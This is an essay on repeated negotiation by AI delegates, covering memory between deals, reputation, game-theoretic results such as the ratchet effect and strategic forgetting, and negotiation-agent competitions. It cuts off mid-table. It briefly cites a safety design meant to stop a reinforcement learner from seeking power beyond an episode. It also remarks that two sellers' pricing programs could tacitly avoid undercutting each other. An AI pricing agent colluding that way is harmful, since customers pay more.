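# Repeated negotiation with the same counterpart and the value of memory between deals

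## What one deal can leave behind for the next

Repeated negotiation is bargaining between the same two parties, such as a manufacturer and its supplier or a union and an employer, over a series of separate deals. After the first deal, each side has seen how the other bargains and has formed expectations. They may also have built up some goodwill or resentment.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP buy through similar vendors. A company has more control over what these agents remember than over what its human buyers do, since people remember last year's talks whether or not their employer wants them to. It can wipe an AI negotiator after every deal, let it keep notes for years, or start a new one each time and give it a file. Which option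 works best depends on what a past deal leaves behind and who needs to hold it.

### A part bought every quarter

Suppose a firm buys 1,000 pump seals from the same supplier every quarter. The firm is the *principal*, and the AI system that negotiates on its behalf is its *delegate*. A *session* is one complete negotiation, from the first offer to an agreement or a failure, so this firm and supplier have four sessions a year.

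The supplier opens at 110 per seal. Another maker would sell the firm an equivalent seal for 105, so the firm should refuse to pay more than that. This figure is its *reservation value*, the worst terms it would accept. Harvard Law School's entry *reservation price* derives the number in the same way: a party lists what it could do without the deal, values each alternative, and uses the best one to set its limit. The supplier's limit is 82, because its costs make any lower price a loss, but the firm never sees that figure. The two limits are 23 per seal apart, which leaves 23,000 a quarter for the parties to divide. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, calls this distance the bargaining range and notes that it can be negative, in which case there is no deal unless at least one party changes its limit.

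These prices are invented, but a recent test of AI agents has nearly the same structure. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model run online shops for a simulated year and bargain with suppliers over stock. One supplier quotes ¥149.81 for an item that sells on the market for ¥199.75. The supplier's floor, which the buying agent never learns, is ¥101.27. The difference between the market price and the floor leaves ¥98.48 per unit to divide, and in one run the same buyer and supplier closed nine deals on the item over the year.

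### What carries over

Suppose the supplier agreed to 88 last spring. A seller that refuses to sell at a loss would not have signed below its floor, so the floor was at most 88. The inference extends to any number of deals. If the floor $c$ stays constant and the past prices were $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$c \le \min(p_1, \dots, p_n),$$

and no later deal can loosen that bound. This is a simple piece of a *counterpart model*, an estimate of the other side's preferences, limits and tactics built from its past behaviour. Computer scientists usually say "opponent modelling". The survey *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (2016) counts four types of attribute that such programs learn about an opponent, and it treats single and multiple sessions as different settings.

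Knowing the spring price can save a delegate money. A delegate that knows only the quote of 110 and its own limit of 105 would think a settlement at 96 was a good result. If it also knows the spring price, it has reason to think 96 is 8 too much, or 8,000 over the quarter. The closed spring deal shows that the supplier's minimum was no higher than the price agreed then, but not whether the supplier would go to 85. An earlier refusal at 85 would be only weak evidence that it wouldn't, since sellers often turn down offers they could afford to take.

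The bound also holds only if the supplier's floor doesn't change. Fan and colleagues keep each supplier's floor constant for the whole year, which is why they can describe the best past price as a bound "that only tightens". Real costs change, and if more expensive rubber raises the supplier's floor to 92, a delegate that insists on 88 ends with no deal, although any price from 92 to 105 would have suited both sides. The best past price may also have been a loss the supplier took in spring to clear old stock. Another limit is that a counterpart model describes only one supplier, not the wider market. Some of the dishonest suppliers in the benchmark have floors inflated towards one and a half times the honest cost, so even the best price a buyer records from them is inflated. Suppliers there also leave the market after a hidden number of orders, and what the buyer learned about their floors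 is then no longer useful.

The supplier has also learned from the firm's past conduct. Twice it agreed a price and then added a surcharge of 3 per seal just before signing. Both times the firm walked away and paid the other maker 105. This quarter the supplier doesn't try to add the surcharge. The saving of 3,000 comes from the firm's *reputation*, meaning what others expect of a negotiator because of its known past conduct. The delegate at the table doesn't need to know about the two walkouts. It only has to avoid giving the supplier a reason to change its mind about the firm.

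Anderson and Shirako (2007), in *The Origins of Reputation*, define reputation as a community's perceptions of a member's personal qualities. They distinguish firsthand reputation, held by people who have dealt with the member, from secondhand reputation, held by people who have only heard about the member. Very little information can be enough to pass a reputation on. Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002), in *Tough guys finish last*, had novices negotiate by email with more experienced people. They told half the novices, who had no past dealings to go on, that their counterparts were experts in distributive bargaining, which aims at the larger share of a fixed sum.

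When a firm negotiates through an AI delegate, it is not obvious whether this reputation belongs to the firm or to the model. If the supplier associates it with the firm, the firm can replace its delegate and keep the benefit. But if the supplier has noticed that a particular commercial model always gives in to surcharges, it will expect the same from every firm that uses that model, including firms it has never dealt with.

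Now suppose a flood hits the supplier's plant, leaving it with 2,000 seals and orders for 5,000. If it shared them out in proportion, the firm would get 400 and have to buy the other 600 elsewhere at 105. Instead, the supplier sets aside the full 1,000 at the usual 88, because the firm paid early last year when the supplier was short of cash. This saves the firm 17 on each of 600 seals, or 10,200. The supplier's decision came from *relationship capital*, the trust, goodwill and shared expectations between two parties that make later deals easier or better. The benefit here is a larger quantity at the usual price, so anyone who judged the relationship by unit prices would miss it.

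The firm has what purchasing researchers call preferred customer status. Schiele, Calvi and Gibbert (2012), in *Customer attractiveness, supplier satisfaction and preferred customer status*, say a buyer has this status when the supplier gives it preferential treatment in allocating resources, for instance when capacity runs short. They point to the Japanese tsunami and the Thai floods of 2011, after which suppliers had to decide who would get the remaining stock. In their account, a supplier first expects a relationship to be rewarding, then compares the results with that expectation, and then compares the customer with others it could serve.

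But a supplier may favour an old customer for reasons other than goodwill. Cachon and Lariviere (2012) analyse "turn-and-earn" allocation, a method common in the car industry, in which a supplier divides scarce production among retailers according to their past sales. A retailer with high past sales gets more stock, as a well-liked one might, but the rule would work the same way if the two companies detested each other. It would therefore be a mistake for a buyer to credit such an allocation to its good manners, or for a researcher to code it as trust.

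### Where the memory sits

The spring price of 88 is probably recorded in several places. The delegate may have it in its own notes. The firm's purchasing office has it in a *principal-held record*, a file on past sessions that the principal keeps and can give, in whole or part, to a new delegate. The supplier has it on its copy of the invoice. A public rating can't record the price, but it can record something about the firm, such as a marketplace score for prompt payment that a supplier can read before first dealing with the firm.

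Wiping the delegate clears only the first of these. The supplier still expects the firm to walk away from surcharges, and its sales manager still remembers the early payment. So a delegate that starts from nothing may negotiate with a counterpart that has ten years of files, and the delegate will benefit or suffer from conduct it has no record of. A delegate that doesn't know about the early payment may also do damage without noticing, for example by accusing the supplier of bad faith in the same quarter that the supplier is doing it a favour.

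*E-Commerce Bench* gives both sides memory, but unequally. The buying agent can keep up to 20 notes, which it writes, revises and deletes itself. It needs these notes because the system drops the oldest parts of its working text when that text grows too long, and never shows it closed deals again. The suppliers receive their own deal history, but a fixed set of rules decides their prices, and a language model only puts each decision into words. Past deals can therefore affect what a supplier says without earning the buyer a discount. This makes the benchmark well suited to studying counterpart models, but it leaves almost no room for relationship capital to affect a price.

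### Remembering the past and caring about the future

A delegate's *objective horizon* is the span of time over which results count toward its goal, either one session or all future sessions. A delegate with a long memory does not necessarily have a long objective horizon. It may read ten years of notes and still have a goal that covers only today's deal.

A theoretical design for a reinforcement learner, a program that learns which actions bring reward, makes the separation exact. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that works in episodes of $m$ steps each. Before episode $i$ it uses the entire history of earlier episodes, $h_{<i}$, to find the most probable model of its environment. It then picks the course of action that maximises

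$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{(i,0)} + r_{(i,1)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)} \mid h_{<i}\right],$$

where the $r$ terms are the rewards of episode $i$ alone. Everything it has ever seen enters to the right of the bar, and no reward from a later episode enters to the left. (In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions so that the agent can learn more.) The purpose was safety: an agent whose goal ends with the episode gains nothing by acquiring power that would pay off afterwards.

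In the quarterly purchase, the delegate's horizon changes what it does with the same notes. Suppose the supplier, under a new manager, tries the surcharge again. Paying it costs the firm 3,000. Refusing it and buying from the other maker costs 17 per seal, or 17,000. A delegate with a one-session horizon pays, but one whose goal counts later quarters might refuse. Refusing costs 14,000 more, so it would pay for itself if it prevented the surcharge in at least five later sessions, ignoring any discount for delay. The refusal deters the supplier only if the supplier remembers it, whether or not the delegate does.

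The reverse is also possible: a principal can tell a delegate with no notes that the firm will be back every quarter, and the delegate can weigh that. Liang and Xu draw a related distinction for time within a single negotiation, between the principal's real cost of delay and the patience that the principal writes into the agent's instructions. They treat that patience as a setting the principal is free to choose. The objective horizon is also a setting, so the firm can choose it separately from the delegate's memory.

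### Three designs, and what "memory helps" leaves out

A *reset delegate* begins each session with no information from earlier ones. It can still learn during a session, for example that the supplier will compromise on delivery dates but not on price. Renting (*Learning in automated negotiation*, 2025) distinguishes this from learning between sessions, and notes that most early editions of the main contest for negotiating programs reset every program before each negotiation.

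A *persistent delegate* keeps and edits its own memory from one session to the next. The rules of the Automated Negotiation League (2022) gave each program a directory where it could save up to 10 gigabytes of any data. The program does not have to keep running between sessions. In the 2021 edition, as Renting describes it, the organisers shut each program down after every run and gave it its saved state at the next start. Such a program still counts as a persistent delegate because it started from material it had prepared for itself.

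The remaining design is a *fresh delegate with a principal-held record*. The firm starts a new delegate every quarter and gives it a file on past prices, the two walkouts and the early payment, perhaps with a warning about the new manager. The firm decides what goes into the file and what the delegate sees. This fits the argument in AI safety for building AI as bounded services instead of long-lived agents. But if the outgoing delegate drafts the file and nobody at the firm reads it before the next delegate does, the firm in effect has a persistent delegate.

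A claim that memory helps should specify whom it helps, because one party's gain can be the other's loss. When remembering the spring price brings a settlement down from 96 to 88, the firm gains 8,000 and the supplier loses 8,000, so the total stays at 23,000. The Automated Negotiation League gave separate prizes for *individual utility*, a party's own score for its deal on a scale from 0 to 1, and *social welfare*, the sum of both parties' scores. A failed session scored 0 for both sides, so a memory that prevents a breakdown can raise both measures. Remembering what the other side cares about can also raise both. If the supplier badly wants to deliver in the first week of the quarter and the firm doesn't mind, a delegate that knows this can agree to that date in exchange for a lower price and leave both better off.

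The counterpart matters as much. Notes on a seller that has a constant floor and doesn't learn from past deals are almost entirely an advantage. But a supplier that also keeps notes will remember that the firm once paid 96 in a hurry, and the delegate's memory of 88 may only offset the supplier's advantage. Being able to recognise the counterpart also matters. In 2013 the league let programs store information, but opponents were anonymous, so no program could adapt to a particular one. In 2022 each program received its opponent's name.

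Fan and colleagues score each repeat purchase against the best price the same agent had already won from that supplier, then compare the result with the score for the same prices in shuffled order. This shows whether an agent holds on to its gains over the year, but not what a reset delegate would have paid for the same goods. Even beating a reset delegate wouldn't be enough to justify persistent memory, because a fresh delegate could get the figure of 88 from a single line in the firm's purchase ledger.

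## What game theory predicts when a bargainer remembers

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It applies to the pump-seal purchase because the supplier may behave differently once it expects the firm to remember. That change in behavior can make the firm's memory worth more than the information in it, or make it a liability.

### One recorded fact can keep both sides honest

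Either side can still cheat after signing a deal. The supplier can ship seals made of cheaper rubber, and the firm can pay three months late. Suppose each side earns 3 in a session if both honour the deal and 1 if both cheat. If only one side cheats, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single session, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and earn 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. By convention, *T* (here 5) stands for the temptation to cheat alone, *R* (3) for the reward of mutual honesty and *P* (1) for the punishment of mutual cheating.

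Repetition changes the sums if each side remembers a breach. Suppose both honour every deal until the other side cheats, and cheat in every session after that. Let $\delta$, the *discount factor*, be what one unit of profit in the next session is worth today. It lies between 0 and 1, and it falls with impatience and with the chance that there will be no next session. A side that always honours its deals earns $R$ in every session. A side that cheats now earns $T$ once and $P$ from then on. Honesty pays if

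$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ and collecting terms gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

So the two sides can stay honest if a unit of profit next quarter is worth at least half a unit now. The threat to answer cheating with cheating is believable, because a side that expects the other to cheat does best by cheating too. But honesty isn't guaranteed, because two sides that expect cheating from the start have no reason to change, however patient they are. Honesty also fails if both sides know which session is the last. Cheating in that session can't be punished later, so both cheat in it. Since they will cheat in the last session anyway, they have no reason to be honest in the one before, and so on back to the first.

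The rule requires very little memory. Each side needs to know only whether the other has ever cheated, and the firm's accounts department can keep that record as well as the delegate can. The supplier behaves honestly because it believes the firm will still have the record next quarter. If the supplier learned that the firm erased its delegates' memories and kept no files, it could ship bad rubber every time.

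Memory alone doesn't prevent cheating. A delegate whose objective covers only the current session effectively has a discount factor of 0, so it cheats even if it knows the supplier keeps perfect records.

Punishing forever is also harsh if a late lorry can be mistaken for a breach. The parties could instead cheat for a set number of sessions and then return to cooperating, but milder punishment only works if they are more patient. With the payoffs above, two sessions of punishment deter cheating only if $\delta$ is at least about 0.62, and three sessions only if it is at least about 0.54. For a punishment of fixed length, the record has to include the date of the breach.

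Economists use the term *relational contract* for a set of informal promises that no court enforces but that the parties keep because their future dealings are worth more to them than cheating. If a party gains $G$ today by breaking a promise but loses $V$ in every later session, it keeps the promise when $\delta \ge G/(G+V)$, which generalizes the condition above.

Suppose the supplier had informally promised the firm its full 1,000 seals in any shortage, and after the flood at the supplier's plant a stranded buyer offers 105 each for 600 of them. Breaking the promise would earn the supplier an extra 17 per seal, or 10,200 in total. An ordinary quarter with the firm earns it 6 per seal, or 6,000. If the firm would respond to a broken promise by leaving for good, the supplier keeps its word out of self-interest alone when $\delta$ is at least 0.63.

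A relational contract requires remembering more than a yes or no. Because the promise is unwritten, someone at the firm has to remember what the supplier promised in order to notice a breach. By the same logic, two sellers' pricing programs can avoid undercutting each other, so their customers pay more.

### Why a seller can earn less by remembering

The seller also learns something from a past deal about how much the buyer was willing to pay, and a buyer who expects the seller to use that information has a reason to hide it.

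In a simple example, a seller with no costs meets the same buyer on two days. The good doesn't keep overnight, so the buyer wants one unit each day. A unit is worth 10 to the buyer with probability 0.7 and 6 with probability 0.3. The value is the same on both days, only the buyer knows it, and neither side discounts the second day. Each day the seller names a price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. The counting is easier with 100 such buyers, 70 with the high value and 30 with the low one.

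The first case is a seller that forgets everything overnight and whose buyers know this. A price of 10 sells to 70 buyers and brings in 700 a day, while a price of 6 sells to all 100 and brings in 600, so the seller charges 10 on both days. High-value buyers gain nothing by refusing on the first day, because the price will be 10 again on the second. The seller takes 1,400 in total, or 14 per buyer.

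Suppose instead that the seller remembers and the buyers don't look ahead. The seller charges 10 on the first day, and 70 people buy. On the second day it charges those 70 people 10 again but lowers the price to 6 for the 30 who refused. It earns 700 + 700 + 180 = 1,580, or 15.8 per buyer, which is 1.8 more than without memory.

Buyers who look ahead spoil this plan. A high-value buyer who pays 10 on the first day gains nothing on either day. One who refuses can pass for a low-value buyer, pay 6 on the second day and gain 4. But if every high-value buyer refused, the seller would learn nothing from a refusal and would keep the price at 10, so only some of them refuse. After a refusal, the seller keeps the price at 10 only if at least 60% of those who refused are high-value buyers, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. All 30 low-value buyers refuse, so at least 45 high-value buyers must refuse too, which leaves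 at most 25 who buy on the first day. The seller then earns 250 on the first day and 700 on the second, or 9.5 per buyer. The seller earns even less with a first-day price between 6 and 10, because there are still no more than 25 first-day buyers and they pay less.

The seller does best by charging 6 on the first day, when everyone buys, and 10 on the second, when 70 people do. That earns 600 + 700 = 1,300, or 13 per buyer, which is 1 less per buyer than the forgetful seller makes. The seller also learns nothing from the first day's sales, because high-value and low-value buyers behave alike.

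The result also holds with more than two kinds of buyer. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) work through a version they credit to Wei Dai, in which the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A forgetful seller charges 0.5 on both days and expects to earn 0.5 in total. A seller that remembers charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 to a buyer who bought and 0.3 to one who didn't, and expects to earn only 0.45. Buyers with values between 0.3 and 0.6 turn down the first-day price even though it is below their value.

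Economists call this behaviour the *ratchet effect*, after the tool that turns only one way. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) studied it in centrally planned economies in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. A planner sets a reward scheme for a factory without knowing how productive the factory is, then revises the scheme after seeing the output. A factory that does its best one year gets a harder target the next, so factories hold back. In their two-period model, the planner may have to offer a first-year scheme that would look too generous if there were no second year, to get the factory to reveal what it can do. They expected some form of the effect in any long relationship where one side has hidden information and the other learns over time.

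Hart and Tirole (1988) applied the problem to a buyer and a seller in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*. Trade gradually reveals the buyer's value, and the parties may be unable to promise not to exploit it. Meng-Yu Liang's lecture notes on the paper, which share its title, cover the case where the seller supplies the good period by period. If buyers are anonymous, a seller that can't commit to future prices still earns as much as one that can, which is 14 in the example above. If the seller recognises its buyers, it earns less. Anonymity has the same effect here as forgetting, because in both cases the seller can't connect today's buyer with yesterday's purchase.

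Longer relationships don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri model a firm and a worker who can deal with each other indefinitely. When both are very patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers the same contract whether or not the worker is productive.

In the pump-seal case, the firm is trying to learn the supplier's floor. Suppose rubber gets cheaper and the supplier could profitably sell at 80 this quarter to win a larger order. If the supplier expects the firm to conclude that its floor is now at most 80, it may prefer to lose the extra order. The lowest price in the firm's file would then be 88, partly because the supplier knows that the file exists. This can't happen in Fan and colleagues' shopping benchmark, where fixed rules set the suppliers' prices, so a buying agent's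 notes look more valuable there than they would against a supplier that thinks ahead.

### How a reputation for stubbornness causes delay

The other side's memory matters in a different way when a bargainer is trying to look tough. The standard model comes from Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). Schlegel and Sun illustrate it with a carpet worth \$12,000 to the buyer and \$2,000 to the seller, so there is \$10,000 to divide. The seller asks for \$10,000 and the buyer offers \$4,000, so each claims \$8,000 of the gain and leaves the other \$2,000.

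The buyer and the seller each have a small chance of being truly stubborn and never settling for less than their opening demand. An ordinary bargainer can imitate a stubborn one by refusing to move. Abreu and Gul prove that when offers can follow one another quickly, the first side to show flexibility in effect accepts the other's demand. If the buyer shows flexibility first, the seller has every reason to keep pretending, so the buyer does best to accept the seller's price right away. Each side therefore has only to decide when to give in.

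Giving in brings \$2,000, and having the other side give in brings \$8,000. Waiting costs money, because both prefer a deal today to the same deal tomorrow. If a day's delay costs a share $r$ of any gain, a buyer who could take \$2,000 now loses $2{,}000r$ by waiting another day. The buyer will put up with that only if the seller is likely enough to give in during the day, which would be worth an extra \$6,000. If the seller gives in at a daily rate $\lambda$, waiting and giving in are equally good when

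$$6{,}000\,\lambda = 2{,}000\,r, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{r}{3}.$$

In the model's only equilibrium (a set of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone), both sides give in at this rate. The buyer would wait if the seller gave in faster, and would give in at once if the seller gave in more slowly.

Each day without a concession makes both sides look more stubborn, since only flexible people give in. Eventually each side is certain that the other is stubborn, and concessions stop. Both must become certain at the same moment. If the seller became certain first, a flexible seller would give in immediately, and a flexible buyer who foresaw this would have held out rather than give in shortly beforehand.

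Suppose each day of delay reduces a deal's value by 10% and each side starts with a 1 in 20 chance of being stubborn. Each side then gives in at a rate of about 3.3% a day. About half of such pairs are still arguing after ten days, and the last concession comes around day 90.

Bargainers can't avoid the delay by agreeing that flexible people should give in immediately. If all flexible people did, anyone who held out for an hour would seem certain to be stubborn and would win \$8,000, so flexible people would hold out too. A flexible bargainer expects \$2,000, no more than they would get by giving in at the start, and a stubborn one expects slightly less. Together, the two bargainers expect less than \$4,000 from a trade worth \$10,000.

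The loss is that large only when every available pose is so greedy. Abreu and Gul also let bargainers choose among many stubborn types to imitate, each with a different demand. As truly stubborn bargainers become very rare, delay disappears and each side's share depends on its patience, so two equally patient people would split almost evenly. For *Bargaining and reputation* (2015), Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer planted stubborn types among their laboratory participants and found that the others imitated them, broadly as the model predicts.

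In the carpet example, which is a single session, a reputation from earlier sessions would change the starting beliefs. Suppose that because of past dealings the seller thinks there is a 20% chance that the buyer is stubborn, while the buyer still thinks there is a 5% chance that the seller is. By Abreu and Gul's formulas, the seller then gives in at the start with probability 0.75. The buyer's expected gain rises from \$2,000 to \$6,500 and the seller's stays at \$2,000, so less of the gain from trade is lost. A delegate with no memory could get this increase for the buyer, provided it opened with \$4,000 and didn't change its offer.

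Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, extend this kind of reasoning to parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can offer enforceable contracts. Repeated play usually allows many outcomes, from lasting honesty to lasting cheating, and they aim to narrow these down.

### Forgetting on purpose

Pretending to be stubborn works only on someone who can remember how long the act has lasted. Schlegel and Sun therefore ask whether the carpet buyer could gain by forgetting. They imagine a pill that makes the buyer lose track of what has happened, including how long the haggling has gone on. The buyer still knows the rules and the two demands. In their solution, the buyer takes the pill in front of the seller and then keeps offering \$4,000 indefinitely. The seller sees that holding out can't sway this buyer and gives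 in. If the chance of a stubborn seller is 1 in 20, the buyer expects to gain \$7,600, compared with \$2,000 from ordinary haggling.

This works only if the seller knows about the forgetting. Suppose the buyer takes the pill secretly and the seller goes on haggling as before. In Abreu and Gul's equilibrium, a flexible buyer expects the same \$2,000 from giving in at any moment up to the point where concessions stop, and less from giving in later. A secretly forgetful buyer who never gives in therefore earns no more than before, and with the numbers above earns about one cent less.

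The pill doesn't help buyers if sellers only suspect that they take it. If suspicion made sellers give in, a buyer would do better without the pill, because a buyer who remembers can recognise a seller who really is stubborn, pay \$10,000 and still gain \$2,000. Buyers would stop taking the pill, sellers would realise this, and the haggling would resume.

Schlegel and Sun's solution has a weakness even when forgetting is visible. A seller who sees the buyer refuse the pill concludes that the buyer is stubborn and gives in, just as if the buyer had taken it. A flexible buyer therefore gets the \$4,000 price either way, but does slightly better without the pill because they can still make a deal with a truly stubborn seller. The pill would be worth taking if many ordinary buyers couldn't get one, since a seller would then have no reason to read its absence as stubbornness. Forgetting also doesn't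 make a buyer stubborn by itself. A buyer who has lost track of time must behave the same way at every moment, but that could mean a small chance of giving in at each one. Schlegel and Sun describe one possible equilibrium and don't show that it is the only one.

The extortion example has firmer logic. A gang demands money from a different business each day and kills any owner who offers too little. A rational gang would rather take a small payment than none, but it kills to protect its reputation, and owners pay the high amount as long as nobody has seen it accept a low one. The outcome depends on that one recorded fact, as did the rule that kept the supplier honest. Forgetting the gang's history doesn't help a single owner, because the gang still kills that owner to frighten the next. If all the owners forget together and the gang sees them forget, there is an equilibrium in which they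 offer little and the gang accepts. The same holds for a supplier that tries surcharges on every customer. If one customer forgets the supplier's history, the supplier will still punish that customer as a warning to the others.

The pill is fiction for people, but Schlegel and Sun suggest that software could forget by running in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. An outsider can check cryptographically which program is running there, and the program can delete what it learned when it finishes. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have extracted secrets from this hardware through side channels such as the timing of memory use. A promise to forget is harder to check than a promise to pay, because a hidden copy of the information leaves no trace in the deal itself.

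### When each policy pays

A record of broken promises is worth keeping whenever the parties expect enough further business to put $\delta$ above the threshold. A record of what the other side was willing to accept is less certain to be worth keeping, because its value depends on how many counterparts look ahead. Suppose that in the two-day example a share $n$ of buyers ignore tomorrow. A seller that charges 10 on the first day, and 6 on the second to anyone who refused, earns $600 + 980n$ per hundred buyers once $n$ is above about 0.36. That beats the forgetful seller's 1,400 only if $n$ is above 0.82. A delegate that mostly meets simple programs might find that large a share ignoring tomorrow, though experienced sales managers seem less likely to do so. Competitions between negotiating programs give some idea of how much a learner gains from weak opponents.

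Instead of forgetting, a seller could reassure a buyer who looks ahead by committing to its prices. If it could bind itself to charge 10 on both days, it would also earn 14, with its memory intact. Acquisti and Varian (2005), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, find that a monopoly seller able to commit to its prices never gains by basing them on what a customer bought before, provided customers look ahead and their values don't change. *The Curse of Knowledge* similarly concludes that a monopolist that recognises groups of customers by their purchases does better not to collect that information.

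That advice depends on the two sides being equally patient. In *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination by a Patient Seller*, Bikhchandani and McCardle (2011) give the seller a discount factor of 0.75 and the buyer one of 0.5, with values again anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller that commits to a flat price of 0.5 expects a profit of 0.4375. If it instead announces and commits to a price of 0.483 at first, then 0.542 after a purchase or 0.424 after a refusal, it expects 0.445. The impatient buyer minds the later increase less than the seller values it, so a small discount now persuades the buyer to accept. If the seller remembers but can't commit, it expects only 0.429. Using memory well raises profit by less than 2% here, and the seller risks losing a similar amount if the buyer doesn't trust the announcement.

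Memory is safer when the other side benefits from being known. Acquisti and Varian find that using purchase history is generally profitable once a seller can offer returning customers better service, or faces competition. The supplier that badly wants to deliver in the first week of the quarter has a similar reason to let the firm remember that preference, since both sides gain from that date, but it has no such reason to reveal that it would sell at 83.

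In these models, memory makes no difference to a final or one-off deal, or when a contract has already fixed every later price. It also can't support honesty between parties too impatient to meet the threshold. In theory, forgetting is better than remembering only when the counterpart looks ahead, the information would mainly shift money from one side to the other, no binding promise is available, and the counterpart can see that the forgetting is real.

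Resetting the delegate rarely meets that last condition, because the firm keeps its invoices and still writes the delegate's instructions. If those instructions set a limit of 88 because the supplier accepted 88 last spring, the earlier price affects the new deal just as it would if the delegate had kept notes. The supplier will keep hiding the lowest price it would accept, and the firm will have given up the delegate's notes without making the supplier more open.

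## Competitions between programs that can learn across sessions

Whether memory helps a program depends partly on its opponents. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has matched programs against a wide range of opponents every year since 2010. Researchers and students write the programs, and the organisers run thousands of sessions between them. The rules allowed programs to keep information from earlier sessions in some years and forbade it in others.

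In the main league, known since 2017 as the Automated Negotiation League (ANL), a session covers several issues at once, such as price, delivery week and warranty. Each program has a private utility function that gives each issue a weight and each option a score, and the weighted scores add up to a number from 0 to 1. The programs take turns making offers until one accepts the other's last offer, one walks away or the deadline passes.

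### Memory rules from 2010 to 2021

For the first three years, programs could not carry information from one session to the next. According to Renting, the organisers let programs store data about anonymous opponents in 2013, withdrew that option after a year, and brought storage back in a different form in 2017 and 2018.

*ANAC 2017* (Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2017 competition, in which three programs at a time bargained over the same scenario, with the same preferences, five times in a row. Renting's later history gives the number as six. Before each repeat, a program could look up the earlier agreements and how good the earlier offers had been for it, but not the full list of offers. This setup resembles the pump-seal purchase, where the item stays the same every quarter. Eighteen teams entered, and eight programs reached the final for individual utility.

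The programs in second and third place used their history much as the firm used the spring price of 88. CaduceusDC16, the runner-up, polled copies of successful programs from earlier years on what to offer and whether to accept. It also rejected any offer below a threshold, which it raised after a good result, for example from 0.6 to 0.8 after a session that brought 0.8. Rubick, in third place, did not go below the best offer it had received from the same opponents. Its designer expected those opponents not to look ahead.

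Such a rule is effective against an opponent that will repeat its past concessions. But it can block a deal if two programs each remember a session that gave them 0.8 and no available agreement gives 0.8 to both.

The winner, PonPokoAgent, scored 0.75 on average and ignored its history. At the start of each session it picked one of five bidding patterns at random, because its designer wanted to stop opponents from using previous sessions to predict its behavior. This made opponents' memories less useful, since an opponent that had worked out the last pattern had only a one in five chance of meeting it again in the next session.

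Its win shows that a program with no memory can beat programs that have one, but not that their memory was useless. The programs differed in many other ways, and Aydoğan and colleagues don't report a run with the history switched off. A second prize, for the product of all three parties' utilities, is even weaker evidence because the top three scores were so close, at 0.509, 0.506 and 0.505. ParsAgent3, in third place, did use its history. If an opponent's offers in the previous session had varied in value by less than 0.3, it classed that opponent as hard-headed and refused to concede.

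The organisers set the same challenge in 2018, then spent two years on programs that only partly know their own principal's preferences. In 2021 they returned to memory, with a fixed set of scenarios that every pair would play. A program could have cheated by saving what it learned from one opponent and using it against the next in the same scenario. To prevent this, the organisers let programs record data during sessions, but only let them study it and change their settings after every pair had finished the scenario. Renting thinks the complexity put entrants off. The league received eight programs, and only two learned between sessions.

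### Files on named opponents

For 2022 the organisers removed the reason for the restrictions by never repeating a scenario. They generated each one at random, with 4 to 10 issues, roughly 200 to 10,000 possible deals and new preferences for both sides. Each program negotiated with every other program 50 times, knowing its opponent's name, with 60 seconds per session, and could save any data in its own directory. To balance out luck in the assigned preferences, the organisers erased all the files and replayed the tournament with the two sides' preferences swapped. They ran the whole procedure 5 times to decide the prizes, and Renting ran it 25 times for a later analysis of 427,500 sessions. Of the 19 working programs that took part, 11 learned between sessions.

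In the 2022 league, preferences changed every session, so only what a program had learned about an opponent's tactics carried over. A record that the opponent had once accepted 88 would have been useless, because the next session was about something else and each side's alternative to a deal was always worth 0. The league's results therefore probably understate the value of memory to a firm that buys the same part every quarter.

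The saved files could be very small. ChargingBoul, which came second in the official contest, saved two whole numbers about its latest session with each opponent, as its designer explains in *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025). For the first number, the program split the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half and counted the different offers in each. If the later half had more, it added 1 to the number and repeated the procedure on that half. A high number meant that the opponent had saved its new offers for the end. At 5 or more, ChargingBoul planned to hold out as well. At exactly 5, it made its own large concessions only in the last 1/32 of the session, just under two of the 60 seconds. For the second number, it applied the same procedure to the value of the offers, to distinguish opponents that conceded from those that didn't.

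DreamTeam109Agent, the official winner, began by trying for a very good deal. For each opponent, it recorded what share of the possible outcomes it would accept, such as only the 5% best for itself, and widened that range for the next session if earlier ones with that opponent had gone badly. It also recorded how quickly the opponent replied, so that it could estimate when the last offer before the deadline had arrived and accept it.

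SuperAgent divided each session into time slots. For each slot, it saved the average value of the offers it received, both to itself and, by its estimate, to the opponent. In the next session, it demanded at least its own average from the matching slot. Near the end, it made offers worth more to the opponent than the opponent's average. It randomized these late concessions so that opponents couldn't count on them.

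Tjaronchery10Agent took a hard line in its first few sessions with each opponent. If this brought nothing worthwhile after three sessions, it softened slightly towards that opponent and could soften again later.

MiCRO kept no memory between sessions and did not model its opponent within a session. It ranked all possible deals from best to worst for itself and moved one step down the list each time the opponent made a new offer. When the opponent repeated an old offer, MiCRO repeated one of its own. It accepted any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make.

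Suppose two copies of MiCRO negotiate the price and delivery week of the pump seals, and the four possible contracts have these utilities:

| Contract | Firm | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 84 per seal, week 3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 84 per seal, week 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 88 per seal, week 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
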